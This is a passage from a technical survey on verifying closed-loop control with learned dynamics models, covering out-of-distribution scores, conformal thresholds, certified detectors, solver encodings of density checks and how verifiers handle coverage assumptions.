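Le Lan and Dinh note that the ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels. The engineer must then choose a background density for the denominator, which is in effect a guess about where unfamiliar pairs would lie. For a plant, one candidate is a uniform distribution over the operating domain, in physical coordinates fixed beforehand.

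### What a conformal threshold guarantees

The engineer still has to choose τ for any of these scores. Conformal prediction, which Tebjou and colleagues used to set the threshold for Christoffel regions, works the same way for other scores. It uses the scores of N familiar samples that were not used to fit the score. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, set the threshold for a false-alarm level α at the (1 − α)(1 + 1/N) quantile of these N scores. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, the quantile is 0.95 × 100/99 = 95/99, so τ is the 95th smallest score.

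Adding one new familiar sample to the 99 makes 100. If these samples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new sample's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds τ only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%, or less if scores can tie. This holds for any score and any distribution.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the risk for one fixed calibration set can exceed α, and that the guarantee does not hold for each particular input. With 99 scores, the threshold's false-alarm rate has about a 9% chance of exceeding 8%.

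The false-alarm rate is also per sample, so false alarms accumulate over a trajectory, as exclusions from the hull did. If the steps were independent, a 5% rate per step would leave only 8% of 50-step trajectories without a false alarm. Because steps within a trajectory are not exchangeable, Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories, computing one high quantile of the scores within each.

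As with the Christoffel regions, the guarantee does not limit how many departures the detector misses, because the calculation uses no unfamiliar data. A detector that ignores its input and returns a random number satisfies the guarantee, with 5% false alarms, but accepts 95% of unfamiliar data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a less contrived case, an experiment that moved outliers step by step towards their nearest familiar neighbours. When they were three quarters of the way there, the detection rate had fallen from 61.5% to 0.4%, while the average false-alarm rate stayed near 5% and the certificate for that rate remained valid. It may be right to accept some outliers that close to familiar data, but the certificate would be valid even if all of them should be rejected.

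A new controller can also break the guarantee on false alarms. In the earlier example with disturbances of up to 0.1 around u = −0.5x, if the score is |u + 0.5x| and the disturbances are uniform, τ will be close to 0.095. The controller u = −0.8x then sets off the alarm at 68% of the states from −1 to 1, and nearly all of those alarms are correct.

The same difficulty arises if an optimiser chooses the inputs, because it tends to pick points where the model is wrong, as in Zhu and Burer's experiments. Ovalle and colleagues' guarantee for an optimised point therefore needs an extra assumption that is hard to check: among points that truly satisfy the constraint, whether the optimiser is allowed to choose a point is independent of whether the conformal set there is correct.

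### Worst-case search and detectors with proofs

Suppose a detector wrongly accepts a patch that makes up one millionth of a region. A hundred thousand random tests will miss the patch about 90% of the time, but a reachable set that contains the region also contains the patch. A verifier that searches for an unsafe trajectory through accepted pairs can find one that passes through the patch. If the verifier only checks whether the detector accepts each pair, it will not flag that trajectory.

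Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, measured how much this matters for image detectors. They started from 200 images of random noise and searched a ball around each for the input a detector rated most familiar. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for detectors trained on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Random noise | Worst case near random noise |
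|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on network features | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure (training on unrelated images) | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| ACET (training on worst-case unrelated images) | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Meinke and Hein's detector | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The Mahalanobis detector would have looked perfect under random testing. In 2026, Stoica and colleagues still describe leading detectors as highly vulnerable to searches for inputs that fool them. Their remedy scores many noisy copies of an input and uses the median and spread of those scores. It improved on earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points, but the evidence for it is experimental.

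Meinke and Hein's detector fits one mixture of Gaussians to familiar data and another to background data, and training keeps every background Gaussian wider than every familiar one. Far from the data, the narrower Gaussians' densities shrink faster, so the ratio of familiar to background density falls towards zero. Their classifier's confidence depends on this ratio, and they prove that it must be close to that of a uniform guess beyond a distance they derive explicitly.

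Meinke and Hein also bound the confidence over a whole ball of inputs. They apply this only to classifiers, but an engineer could adapt it to a plant by thresholding the ratio of familiar to background density directly. For example, if both densities are Gaussians centered at zero, with width 1 for the familiar density and 2 for the background, the ratio is 2·exp(−3x²/8), which is 0.00017 at x = 5. For every x within 1 of 5, the familiar density is at most its value at 4 and the background density is at least its value at 6, so the ratio is at most about 0.06. This bound is loose, since the true maximum is 0.005, but with a threshold of 0.1 it proves that the detector rejects everything from 4 to 6.

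Close to the data, such proofs are much weaker. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, say that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough there for complex images. They train a separate network to tell familiar from unfamiliar images, using interval arithmetic to limit its output in a small box around each unfamiliar training image. A sign constraint on its last layer also forces low confidence far from the data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, classification accuracy was 94.99%, against 95.01% for an ordinary network. The AUROC against house numbers was 98.3%. Unlike the ordinary network, the method also guaranteed an AUROC of at least 53.3% when every pixel of the unfamiliar images could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

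The method needs examples of unfamiliar data for training, and its guarantees cover only small boxes around given unfamiliar inputs. Meinke and colleagues found that, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, no method of the time had a useful provable limit on how many altered unfamiliar images it would accept. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes certified detectors as having one-sided guarantees. Some guarantee that every input they flag is adversarial but can miss other adversarial inputs, while others guarantee that they reject every adversarial input within a set size of change but also reject some clean inputs. A safety proof needs the second kind, because wrongly rejecting a clean input only leaves the engineer without a proof.

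For plants with few variables, distance to the nearest recording already provides a guarantee of this kind if the engineer computes it on the pairs themselves rather than on network features. Moving a pair by R changes this distance by at most R. If a pair is 5 away from the nearest recording, every pair within 1 of that pair is at least 4 away from every recording, so any threshold below 4 rejects them all. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar data, but the verifier has to account for every recording.

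## Putting density and novelty checks into a verifier

A verifier works with equations and inequalities, so an engineer must write a density or novelty score in that form before using it in a proof. Here q(z) is a score that is high for familiar pairs z = (x, u), such as a density or the negative of a novelty score, and D is the set of pairs with q(z) ≥ τ.

An engineer can encode the check in two ways. One is to add the inequality q(z) ≥ τ, or its opposite, to the constraints on z. The other is to replace z with F(w), where F is a generative network that turns a vector w of random numbers into realistic data. If the engineer limits w to a ball, the verifier considers only the pairs that F produces from that ball.

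### Solvers for ReLU networks

*Mixed-integer programming* extends linear programming with variables that can only be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) encodes a learned dynamics model in this way. It first bounds the input a of each ReLU unit with interval arithmetic. If a can't be positive, the output y is zero, and if a can't be negative, y equals a. Any other unit needs a binary variable δ. For a between −0.5 and 0.5, the constraints are

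y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ 0.5δ, y ≤ a + 0.5(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces y to be zero, and setting δ = 1 forces y to equal a. Solvers usually start by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then fix the binary variables one by one where necessary. With δ relaxed, the constraints allow y up to 0.5a + 0.25, the same upper line as in the earlier CROWN example.

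In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, but it was only 0.36 seconds for a dynamics model with 100 ReLU units and 0.8 seconds for one with 200. Larger encodings can be impractical to solve. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) reports that embedding a 64 × 512 ReLU network for 500 samples increased the number of variables from 500 to 5.9 million, and the solver SCIP timed out after two hours.

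*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers look for numbers that satisfy a formula made of equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". To prove a property, the engineer has the solver search for a violation, and the property holds if the solver shows that none exists. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) explains that efficient solvers such as Marabou need formulas built from linear pieces, while a network with tanh units may need a slower solver such as dReal. Bound propagation is faster and accepts more kinds of function, but it is less exact.

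### Scores as constraints

*Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) compares constraints, based on six descriptions of the data, that are meant to stop an optimiser from choosing inputs where a trained model is unreliable. The same formulas apply to a state-control pair. One of the six descriptions is the convex hull, written with weighted averages as before.

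The limit on Mahalanobis distance is (z − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(z − μ) ≤ γ², where μ is the mean of the recordings and C is their covariance matrix. This describes an ellipsoid, which is convex, so solvers handle it easily. If the recordings are Gaussian, the chi-squared distribution gives the γ² for which the ellipsoid contains a chosen share of the data. For three variables and 95%, γ² is 7.81.

A limit based on *principal components* restricts how far z can be from the flat subspace spanned by the directions in which the recordings vary most. This limit is also convex but, like the linear reconstruction error described earlier, it lets z move any distance within the subspace. Shi and colleagues kept all but one direction, so their constraint restricted z in only one direction.

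*Isolation forests* need binary variables. Each tree in the forest takes a random subsample of the recordings and repeatedly splits it at a random value of a random variable. A recording far from the others tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a leaf at a small depth suggests an outlier. Each leaf ℓ of tree t corresponds to a box with lower limits l and upper limits u. Shi and colleagues give each leaf a binary variable y and, apart from a small margin at the upper limits, require

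Σ_ℓ y_tℓ = 1 for every tree t,

y_tℓ = 0 for every leaf of depth d or less,

Σ_ℓ l_jtℓ y_tℓ ≤ z_j ≤ Σ_ℓ u_jtℓ y_tℓ for every tree t and coordinate j.

The pair must therefore fall in a deep leaf of every tree. This is stricter than the usual rule, which averages the depth over all trees. It also gives an exact test for a reachable box without integer programming. The box lies in D if it touches no shallow leaf in any tree.

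The drawback is that every leaf contains at least one recording, so a hole in the data always lies in the leaves of neighboring recordings. The forest excludes the hole only if some of those leaves are shallow. This may partly explain why isolation forests did so badly in the tests by Tebjou and colleagues.

For nearest neighbours, Shi and colleagues limit the average distance from z to its K nearest recordings, where distance is the sum of the coordinate differences. The encoding grows with the amount of data. With K = 1, three variables and 1,000 recordings, it adds 1,000 binary variables and 7,001 continuous ones.

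### Gaussian kernels and global optimisation

A one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel accepts z if

Σ_i α_i exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²) ≥ ρ.

The sum is over the *support vectors*, the recordings that training gives a positive weight α_i. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate with fewer bumps. The accepted region can bend, have holes or consist of separate pieces, so it is generally not convex. A solver then needs *global optimisation*, which divides the space into boxes, bounds the functions on each and discards the boxes that cannot contain a solution.

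Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, use this constraint only where a convex hull would clearly be wrong. They first apply *persistent homology*, which involves growing balls around the recordings and tracking the radii at which holes and separate clusters appear and disappear. If a hole or a gap between clusters lasts over a wide range of radii, they train a support vector machine. Otherwise, they use the hull. This test misses boundaries that curve inwards without forming a hole or gap.

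They compared both regions on eight two-dimensional data sets by training a small network on each set and minimising its prediction within each region. The support vector machine gave a much lower error at the minimum on five of the eight and about the same on the other three. The largest difference was on a banana-shaped set, where the error was 8.52 with the hull and 0.11 with the support vector machine. On a plain square of data, the error was 2.14 with the hull and 0.07 with the support vector machine, because the hull also included the space around a few noisy outliers.

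How the engineer writes the constraint greatly affects the solving time. A common form gives each support vector two extra variables, one for its distance from z and one for its kernel value. Schweidtmann and colleagues instead substituted the formulas for these values into the inequality, leaving only the original inputs as variables. With 48 to 103 support vectors, their solver MAiNGO took between 140 and more than 1,000 seconds with the extra variables, but at most 0.75 seconds without them. Problems with the hull took at most 0.11 seconds without the extra variables.

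A plant model would be harder, because it has more inputs and usually more data. The training parameter ν, which was set to 0.03, is a lower limit on the fraction of recordings that become support vectors. A million recordings would therefore produce at least 30,000 support vectors.

### How the constraints compared

Shi and colleagues used the same seven test functions as Zhu and Burer. They drew ten data sets of 1,000 noisy points for each function and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network to each data set, which made 210 problems. They then minimised each fitted model under each constraint. The table shows how much, compared with using no constraint, each constraint brought the true value at the chosen point closer to the true minimum and reduced the prediction error there.

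| Constraint | Gap to true minimum reduced by | Prediction error reduced by |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| Support vector machine, approximate solver | 64.3% | 75.1% |
| Support vector machine, global solver | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Principal components | 21.3% | 23.3% |

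The isolation forest was also fast. On a function with four inputs, most problems took less than two seconds to solve with every constraint except the support vector machine. With linear regression as the model, the global solver used nearly the full hour on all ten support vector problems and finished only two.

This ranking is weaker evidence about coverage than it seems. The data came from Gaussian distributions centred on the true minimum, so any constraint that kept solutions near the middle of the data would do well. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment without the points around the minimum, and the isolation forest still found the best solutions in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model. But a solution inside the hole this left could score well despite being far from any data. The nearest-neighbour constraint used only the tenth of the data with the best recorded values,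 which helps an optimiser but would describe coverage poorly. None of the fitted models explained more than 45% of the variation in new data on average, so many of the errors probably came from poor fits rather than missing data.

### Density level sets as images of a ball

Normalizing flows suit both encodings because they are invertible. Let F be the direction that maps w to z. Abu Zaid and colleagues build F mainly from *additive coupling* layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, w_A and w_B, and computes

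z_A = w_A, z_B = w_B + m(w_A),

where m is a ReLU network. Subtracting m(z_A) from z_B undoes the layer, so F and its inverse both consist of linear pieces. The layer's Jacobian is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1 and the layer doesn't change volumes. The other layers are invertible linear maps, which multiply every volume by the same factor. The determinant of F is therefore a constant.

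The second ingredient is a *Laplacian* distribution for w, in which each coordinate has density ½exp(−|w_j|). If ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the d coordinates, the log-density of w is −‖w‖₁ − d·log 2. The formula for the density of a flow then gives

log p(z) = −‖F⁻¹(z)‖₁ − d·log 2 − log |det J|,

where J is the Jacobian of F. Only the first term depends on z, so p(z) ≥ τ exactly when ‖F⁻¹(z)‖₁ ≤ r for some radius r. In other words, the density level set is the image under F of the *L1 ball* ‖w‖₁ ≤ r, which is a diamond in two dimensions.

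With a Gaussian in place of the Laplacian, the ball would be round, and linear constraints could not describe it exactly. The constant determinant also matters. If F stretched space by a factor of two wherever the first coordinate of w was positive, it would halve the density there, and the level set would need radius r − log 2 there and r elsewhere.

The engineer chooses r to give the level set the desired probability. For three variables and 95%, r is 6.3.

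Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. They connected a flow for one digit to a classifier and asked Marabou for an image that the classifier would label as that digit with low confidence. Without the flow, Marabou returned visual noise. When w was limited to the densest 1% of the distribution, it returned images that looked like sevens and eights.

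They also timed proofs for classifiers with 1 to 15 layers. Marabou was up to 70 times slower than the bound propagation tool ERAN, but both finished within seconds. When they enlarged the set of inputs, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set that took ERAN 20 milliseconds. These proofs covered only part of the level set, because ERAN needed the input set to be a zonotope, and an L1 ball in more than two dimensions is not one.

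A harder problem is that solvers tend to return points at the corners of the L1 ball, which can be very unlike the data. In 100 dimensions, even the 1% level set has a radius of about 78, so it includes points with one coordinate at 78 and the rest at zero. The probability that a given coordinate of a sample is that large is e⁻⁷⁸. For a 16-variable plant model and a 95% level set, the radius is 23 and that probability is about one in ten billion. With three variables instead of 16, it is 0.2%, so the problem is much milder.

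Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced it by choosing a distribution in which ‖w‖₁ does not grow with the number of dimensions. This distribution fitted full-size digit images better than the Laplacian but was worse on all three two-dimensional data sets they tried. With either distribution, the solver handles the fitted density exactly, but that density may be high where there are no recordings.

### A decoder in front of the network

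*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) uses the second encoding with other generative models, including the variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses each input to a few numbers w, and a decoder F reconstructs the input from them. Training keeps w close to Gaussian. The paper's method, DFV, puts the decoder in front of the network being verified, so existing tools can treat the two as one network with input w. These tools need linear constraints, so DFV replaces the ball of radius c with the cube in which every coordinate lies between −c and c.

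Toledo and colleagues tested DFV with seven tools, two networks and 93 generative models. Four of the tools only search for violations, and three can also prove that none exist. For the first network, which classifies images of clothing, they judged whether a violation looked like real data by measuring how well a larger autoencoder could reconstruct it, on a similarity scale where a perfect match scores 1. The median score was below 0.1 without DFV and above 0.6 with it. Fewer violations were found with DFV. For example, the number found by the search tool PGD fell from 85 to 71 out of a possible 100.

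No verifier proved any of the properties for the original classifier, but one of them, nnenum, proved 25 problems with the decoder added. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nnenum had stopped with numerical errors on many of the original problems. The decoder was tiny, with two inputs and 24 hidden units, so that every tool could run it. Because it has only two inputs, the proofs cover only a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space.

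The second network, DroNet, steers a drone from camera images and has over 475,000 neurons, which was too many for the verifiers. PGD found violations of all ten properties without a generative model, of six with an autoencoder, and of two with a generative adversarial network. Because the network was the same each time, these results show that whether a property appears to hold "on the data" depends heavily on the generative model. If the generative model fails to produce some realistic inputs, any violations on those inputs will be missed. Toledo and colleagues note that generative adversarial networks are generally thought to have this weakness.

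A decoder with fewer inputs than z has variables causes a further problem in a closed loop. Suppose the first pair is F(w) for some w. The dynamics model and controller determine the next pair, which will usually lie slightly off the surface formed by the decoder's outputs. A verifier that required every pair to be an exact output would find almost no trajectories beyond the first step, so it would vacuously prove nearly any property. The engineer can avoid this by accepting any pair within a distance r of some F(w). A flow doesn't have this problem, because every z has exactly one w.

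### Searching for an uncovered step

An optimiser needs the constraint q(z) ≥ τ because it is free to choose z. In a closed loop, the controller and model determine the pairs, so a verifier that has to prove they are all covered searches for one that is not. As before, R(0) is the initial set, π the controller and g the learned model. The query is to find states x(0), …, x(T) and controls u(0), …, u(T−1) such that

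x(0) is in R(0),

u(t) = π(x(t)) and x(t+1) = g(x(t), u(t)) for t = 0, …, T−1,

q(x(t), u(t)) < τ for at least one t from 0 to T−1.

If no solution exists, every prediction along every T-step trajectory starts from a covered pair. The query leaves out the last state because the model makes no prediction from it. In the earlier example with x(t+1) = 1.2x(t), leaving it out extends the proof from three-step trajectories to four-step ones.

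The engineer can also run a separate query for each step t. Each query covers only the first t steps, so the early queries are small. The smallest t whose query succeeds is the earliest step at which a trajectory can leave the training data.

This query reverses the inequality that Shi and colleagues encode, which replaces the convex constraint of staying inside a Mahalanobis ellipsoid with the harder, nonconvex constraint of being outside it. Their nearest-neighbour constraints can't simply be reversed either. Their encoding only requires the distance variables to be at least as large as the true distances, so a solver searching for large distances could inflate them and report a departure at a recorded pair.

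The example is a small plant model with two state variables and one control. The controller and the model each have 20 ReLU units, so over ten steps the networks need at most 400 binary variables. The table shows how many more each score adds. The distance to the nearest recording is measured as the largest coordinate difference, and the forest has 100 trees, each with 30 deep and 10 shallow leaves.

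| Score | Require one covered pair | Find one uncovered pair | Search all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Flow with 30 ReLU units and a Laplacian | 30 | 33 | 330 |
| Isolation forest | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Nearest of 1,000 recordings | 1,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |

A covered pair only has to be close to one recording, so one variable per recording is enough. An uncovered pair has to be far above or below every recording in at least one of three coordinates, which takes six variables per recording. Choosing the step takes up to ten more variables in each case.

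The forest's variables are easier to handle than their number suggests, because an uncovered pair needs to be in only one of the 1,000 shallow leaves, so the solver could check the leaves one at a time. If the verifier already has a reachable box for each step, it can also drop the leaves and recordings that are too far from that step's box to matter.

### Bounding the score over a reachable set

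Alternatively, the verifier can compute reachable sets in the usual way and find a lower bound on q over each. If the bound is at least τ at every step, all the pairs are covered. This method adds no variables to a solver.

For Gaussian kernels, the bound is simple because each bump is lowest at the point of the box farthest from its centre. *Tree-Independent Dual-Tree Algorithms* (2013) describes the use of the smallest and largest distances between two boxes to bound kernel values, as a way of speeding up density estimates. Applied to a reachable box B and the support vector score, this gives

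q(z) ≥ Σ_i α_i exp(−γ·d_max(B, z_i)²) for every z in B,

where d_max is the largest distance from z_i to any point of B. As *Dual-Tree Fast Gauss Transforms* (2011) points out, such distances take time proportional to the number of dimensions. Every term is positive, so the verifier can ignore distant recordings and the bound remains valid. It can also put a box around a group of recordings and use one distance for all of them.

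Suppose the recordings are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and q is the sum of a Gaussian bump of height 1 and width 0.1 at each. On the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, q is about 2.51 everywhere, but the bound is only 0.90, because it evaluates each bump at the point farthest from its recording, and no single point is farthest from all the recordings. Splitting the interval in half raises the bound to 1.51, and splitting it into four raises it to 2.01. Two pieces are enough for a threshold of 1.4.

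Other scores need different bounds. The Mahalanobis distance anywhere in a zonotope is at most the distance at its centre plus the sum of its generators' lengths in the Mahalanobis norm. For a flow, the verifier can use CROWN to bound each coordinate of F⁻¹(z), add up the largest absolute values and compare the total with r.

If the verifier encloses the state-action pairs (x, π(x)) in a box, the box also includes pairs that the controller never produces, and a low value of q at one of those causes a false alarm. Treating q(x, π(x)) as a single function of x avoids this.

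### Related work on closed loops

No published system seems to perform either check over a closed loop with a learned dynamics model, though a short search could miss one. The query and the score bound above combine existing parts.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, come close to the second encoding. Their generative network replaces a camera, and its inputs are the state and a few physical quantities such as lighting, each limited to an interval. The verifier lets these quantities change independently at every step. Using an existing generative model of the camera on an emergency braking task, they settled every part of the state space, including the 38% that an earlier verifier had left undecided. With their own model, they settled over 80% of the state space in a colour version of the task. However,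 the equations of motion are given, and the limits describe viewing conditions rather than the training data of a dynamics model.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) also verifies a control loop with a learned camera model. It uses a few simulations to choose which state variable's range to split, picking the one whose two halves lead to the most different control actions. A similar rule might help where a score bound is too loose.

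*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) learns the dynamics by compressing the state with an autoencoder and modelling the compressed motion with Gaussian process regression, with guarantees on the result. A Gaussian process's uncertainty normally grows with distance from its data, so this approach may penalise poor coverage without a separate density threshold.

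Shen and Chou already compute reachable sets for neural dynamics models in up to 72 dimensions, in batches on graphics processors. A score bound could use those sets directly, but in that many dimensions it would probably need too many splits to be useful.

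## Assuming that trajectories are covered and proving it

A verifier can treat the condition that every state-control pair lies in D as an *assumption*, and consider only the trajectories that satisfy it, or as a *proof obligation*, in which case it must show that all trajectories satisfy it. The earlier query for an uncovered step treats coverage as an obligation. An engineer who adds q(z) ≥ τ to an existing safety query, as one would add a constraint to an optimisation problem, makes coverage an assumption.

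### Two verdicts on the same loop

Take the model x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) again, with recordings from −1 to 1, starts from −0.5 to 0.5, and unsafe states from 2 upwards. With coverage as an assumption, the solver looks for a trajectory of T steps in which

x(0) is in [−0.5, 0.5],

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) and −1 ≤ x(t) ≤ 1 for t = 0, …, T−1,

x(t) ≥ 2 for some t from 0 to T.

No such trajectory exists for any T, because a prediction from a state of at most 1 is at most 1.2. The verifier therefore reports that the loop is safe for any number of steps. It reaches this result by excluding every trajectory that leaves [−1, 1] before its last step.

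| Steps | No coverage condition | Coverage assumed | Starts dropped | Coverage as an obligation | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | safe | safe | 0% | proved | safe |
| 5 | safe | safe | 3.5% | fails | safe |
| 6 | safe | safe | 20% | fails | unsafe |
| 8 | unsafe | safe | 44% | fails | unsafe |

Over eight steps, assuming that trajectories are covered produces a proof of safety where there would otherwise be a correct warning. If coverage must be proved instead, even the five-step proof fails, because the trajectory that starts at 0.5 reaches 1.037 at step 4, which is outside the training data.

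A common safeguard against vacuous proofs is to remove the unsafe condition from the query and check that some trajectory satisfies the remaining conditions. That check passes here for every T, because a trajectory that starts at zero stays at zero. The check would detect an assumption that excludes every trajectory, but not one that excludes only the dangerous ones.

The same mistake is possible without a solver. A verifier that computes reachable sets might clip each set to D before computing the next one, perhaps to keep the sets small. Clipping drops the trajectories that leave D, just as the assumption does, so the largest state in the example would stay at 1.2.

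A proof that assumes coverage still shows that every trajectory is safe for as long as its predictions start in D. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines an assumption as a condition that connects a guarantee about a model to one about the real system. It collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and finds that papers rarely state their assumptions about neural networks.

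### The induction over steps

Proving that the model's trajectories stay in D is not enough, because the plant's trajectories differ from them. Suppose the engineer has an error bound ε, obtained as described earlier, that holds at every pair in D. The verifier then computes reachable sets for the model with an added disturbance w of size at most ε:

S(0) = R(0),

S(t+1) contains g(x, π(x)) + w for every x in S(t) and every w with ‖w‖ ≤ ε.

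For boxes and the maximum norm, this means widening each new box by ε on every side. We must prove that (x, π(x)) lies in D for every t = 0, …, N−1 and every x in S(t).

If the verifier proves this obligation, the plant's state lies in S(t) at every step up to N. This holds at step 0 because the plant starts in R(0). Suppose the plant's state x(t) lies in S(t) for some t below N. The pair (x(t), π(x(t))) then lies in D by the obligation, so the error bound applies to it. The plant's next state is therefore g(x(t), π(x(t))) + w for some w of size at most ε, and S(t+1) contains all such states. The last set, S(N), may extend outside D, but like all the other sets, it has to avoid the unsafe states.

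The table shows the largest state in each set for the running example.

| Step | No disturbance | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.786 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.864 | 0.973 | 1.046 |
| 4 | 1.037 | 1.198 | 1.305 |

With ε = 0.03, the sets stay in [−1, 1] up to step 3, so the proof covers four steps, and the plant's state at step 4 is at most 1.198. With ε = 0.05, the proof covers only three steps. The largest error that still allows four steps is about 0.037, the solution of 0.864 + 3.64ε = 1.

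The induction proves that the plant stays within the sets and also that the model can reproduce the plant's whole sequence of outputs, since the plant's own errors form a permitted sequence of disturbances. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, call the second property *trace conformance*. They distinguish it from the weaker *reachset conformance*, where the model's reachable set at each step contains every output the plant can produce at that step. In their pendulum example, the measured angle is either a or −a at step 1 and keeps the same value at step 2. Both reachable sets are {−a, a}, but the pendulum never goes from a to −a. Because the induction gives trace conformance, the engineer can also transfer requirements that link several steps.

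Lützow and colleagues use linear programming to find small uncertainty sets, rather than a single ε, with which a given model accounts for all the measured trajectories. They also bound the probability that a new trajectory does not fit. These sets could be tighter than a uniform ε, but the guarantee is then a probability over trajectories like the measured ones, not a bound for every pair in D.

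### Where the argument becomes circular

Loosely, the plant stays close to the model because the error bound holds, the bound holds because the plant is in D, and the plant is in D because it stays close to the model. This argument would be circular if all three claims were about the same step, but the induction uses the bound at step t only after showing that the plant's pair at step t is in D.

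The argument fails if the verifier continues after a set has left D. With ε = 0.03, continuing the calculation gives a largest state of 1.79 at step 6, but the plant in the example reaches 2.131 at that step, even though the model has no error inside D. Adding a disturbance did not help because the sets after step 4 depend on an error bound for states above 1, and no such bound exists.

A verifier may compute all N sets first and compare them with D afterwards. If every set lies inside D, the verifier never used the bound outside D. If some sets don't, the first of those is still valid, because the verifier computed it from a set inside D, but the engineer has to discard every later set, including any that lie inside D.

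### The eroded region

The verifier can also build the margin into D by using the *eroded region*, which consists of the points of D that lie at least ε from everything outside D. As Knuth and colleagues explain, if the plant's current state is in D and the model's prediction is in the eroded region, the plant's next state must be in D, because it is at most ε from the prediction.

For ε = 0.05, the interval [−1, 1] erodes to [−0.95, 0.95]. The prediction from 0.83 is 0.996, which is outside the eroded interval, so the test fails at step 3, as it did with the widened sets. The two tests are equivalent because a set widened by ε fits inside D exactly when the original set fits inside the eroded region.

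The starting states still have to include the errors from earlier steps. Without disturbances, the largest states in the first three sets are 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864, all below 0.95. But the plant may still be outside D at step 3, because with disturbances it may be at 0.83 by step 2, and from there it can reach 1.046. Knuth and colleagues can check a single planned trajectory because their controller steers back to the plan at every step, which stops the errors from accumulating. This correction can't be assumed when verifying a controller that is already given.

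D contains state-control pairs, but a prediction is only a state. With a fixed controller π, the engineer can collect the states x for which (x, π(x)) lies in D and erode that set by ε. Eroding D itself by ε may leave too small a margin, because an error in the state also changes the control. For example, under u = −10x, a state error of ε changes the control by 10ε and moves the pair by about 10.05ε.

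The proof by Knuth and colleagues seems to have a gap. Their planner requires the ball of radius ε around each planned state-control pair to lie in D. During the run, the state can be off by ε, and the controller changes the control to compensate. For the plant x + u, a state error of ε requires a control change of −ε, so the pair moves by 1.41ε and can leave the ball. Their induction applies the error bound at this corrected pair, but the planner does not appear to check that the pair is in D. They already compute a limit on the size of the correction, so including it in the margin should close the gap.

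Some shapes of D are harder to erode than others. For a box, the verifier moves each side inwards by ε. For a hull, it replaces each face a·z ≤ b with a·z ≤ b − ε‖a‖. For a union of balls, shrinking every ball by ε is safe but can remove too much. Suppose the recordings are at 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 and the balls have radius 0.1. With ε = 0.06, the eroded region is the interval from −0.04 to 1.04, but the shrunken balls have radius 0.04 and leave gaps of 0.02 between neighbours. It may then be better to widen the reachable set and split it, as described earlier.

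### Keeping the assumption and monitoring it

If the verifier can't prove coverage, the engineer can leave it as an assumption and check it while the system runs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes turning the assumptions of a proof into run-time guards that trigger fail-safe actions. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applies a method of this kind to a network that Audi developed. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow.

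One method aims to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as inequalities on pixels, so the method trains a small classifier to recognise it from the values of neurons in a layer near the output. The verifier ignores the earlier layers and searches for neuron values in that layer for which the classifier detects a right bend and the later layers produce a forbidden output. If there are none, the property holds for every image, provided the classifier is always right.

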